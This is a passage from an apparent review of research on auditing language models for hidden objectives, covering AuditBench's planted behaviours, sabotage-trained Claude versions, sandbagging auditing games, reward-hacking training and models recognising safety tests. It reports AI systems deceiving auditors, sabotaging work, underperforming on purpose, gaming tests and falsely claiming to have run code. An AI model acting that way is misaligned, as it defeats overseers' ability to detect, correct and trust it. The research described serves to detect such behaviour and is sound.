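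In the rebuilt model, Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that was active when the model unnecessarily quoted a country's population, added decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the training documents about the biases. One would expect such a feature if a single aim lay behind these habits. However, it was also active on text about chemistry and technology, and the researchers did not try changing it. They knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor. A stronger test would be to suppress the feature and see whether all the habits weakened together, including the five that training had never rewarded.

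### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. For example, one version of the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another is sceptical about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used a weaker and a stronger method to train the models not to confess. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

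The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one other tool. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 attempts for each model and tool. In the table, a "helper" is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and collects the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
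|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, having it write the user's next message, or having it continue plain text, all without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Reading records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
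| Shifting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five tools read or changed activations, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the target. With the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for the document-trained models and 3.8 points for the conversation-trained ones. The four groups are the same size, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. The honesty tool did much worse than chat alone, and the other four tools averaged about 38% or 39%.

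So the best tools used only the model's text. But this comparison isn't fair either, because those tools had a helper and the activation tools did not. Without a helper, the same text-based tools were no better than chat, so their advantage probably came from the number and variety of the prompts. By contrast, three of the activation tools used the same 50 general prompts every time.

The highest success rates, 86.6% and 82.6%, came when document-trained models continued plain text with a helper. Plain text is close to the format in which these models had learned about the behaviour, so the tool may have worked by getting them to reproduce their training documents. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

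In an earlier study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) also found that text-based methods did better. One of their models gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Writing the start of the model's answer was the most effective way to help an auditor guess such secrets. Reading activations also helped consistently, but less.

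### Where internal evidence helped

With chat alone, the AuditBench agent discovered the scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 attempts on one version of the model. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight. The autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the model's answers confirmed the bias. A different activation tool led to success in 14 attempts, but two of the text-based tools with a helper did so in 15.

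None of the activation tools helped with the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. As long as the user doesn't mention an employer, its answers could come from either an even-handed reviewer or one that flatters a particular group. Its activations on general prompts may also look ordinary, because those prompts don't trigger the behaviour. But when the agent used a helper to have the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This suggested a situation in which the two kinds of reviewer would answer differently, and the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

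The agents sometimes had the right evidence but did not use it. For example, one model writes programs that pass the given tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Shifting activations towards honesty misled the agents because models often confessed to faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated.

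### Audits that include harmless models

AuditBench allows ten guesses and doesn't penalise the nine that may be wrong, but in a real audit someone would have to decide which of the ten to believe. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this more directly by including harmless models. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human auditor, who did not know which models were which, had two hours to examine the results.

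He classified all five correctly from their behaviour. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores revealed only one saboteur, because thousands of other conversations outnumbered the few damning ones. In one of the damning conversations, a model wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result gives little evidence about models that do.

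In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem with five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the models' answers alone were not enough to identify the underperforming models.

A simpler system's answers can be enough to reveal a hidden flaw. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare from 25 facts about them. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could only request predictions from these models, and it found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. However, 60% of the reported problems that a program could check failed the check. Most of these were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described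 something that was not in the model. An auditor can systematically vary 25 inputs, but nobody can do this for every text a person might type into a language model.

### Aims that nobody planted

Researchers who plant an objective in a model can check whether an auditor has found it. When a model acquires an objective in ordinary training, there is no known answer to check against. If an auditor finds nothing, the model may have no hidden objective, or she may not have tested it in a situation that would reveal one.

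Planted objectives may also be easier to find. *AuditBench* warns that narrow training of this kind changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, and *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds that the changes are concentrated in the weights. But researchers train these models to resist questioning, which could make them harder to audit than a model that acquired its objective by accident.

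Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a case closer to ordinary training. Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It learned to cheat on such tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It might have kept its ordinary values outside tasks that resembled its training, or it might have learned to do whatever would earn a good grade and refused only because no grade was at stake. The researchers made harmful requests again, this time with a visible grader, and could then get the model to comply. This counts against the idea that its refusals were independent of grading.

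A refusal in a test can also be ambiguous because the model may have recognised the test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports on audits of Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool that translates activations into English. In one test, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. It refused on ethical grounds without mentioning that it might be in a test, but the translations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool detected recognition of the test in more than 5% of cases, though the model rarely mentioned it. The translations could be wrong, and even a correct one would not show that the model refused because it recognised the test. To find that out, a researcher would have to alter the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether the refusal changed.

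Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often engaged in "metagaming" (reasoning about the evaluation itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with data from real use and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour.

Another approach is to train a model a little further and see what it learns quickly. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) first tried this on five models with planted behaviours and five similar models without them. Ten kinds of unusual prompt did not distinguish the two groups. The researchers then trained 5% of each model's parameters on overt examples of the behaviour, and in every pair the model with the planted behaviour learned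 to show it faster and more widely. For much the same reason, Evans had suggested looking at how people learn.

Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it angry with users or recommend hard drugs. They trained the model on examples of each behaviour and divided its score after training 5% of the adjustable parameters by its score after training all of them. The ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The training test therefore agrees with the prompt search, which is useful when the correct answer is unknown. But Qwen's earlier safety training may have made anger and drug recommendations especially hard to learn, so slow learning need not mean that a tendency is absent.

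Comparing models avoids part of this problem. Gemma3-27b-it, an open model from Google, expresses apparent distress in some long conversations. It needed a smaller share of its parameters to learn to do so openly than two other models did. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The method also requires examples of the suspected behaviour, so an auditor can use it only to test an existing suspicion.
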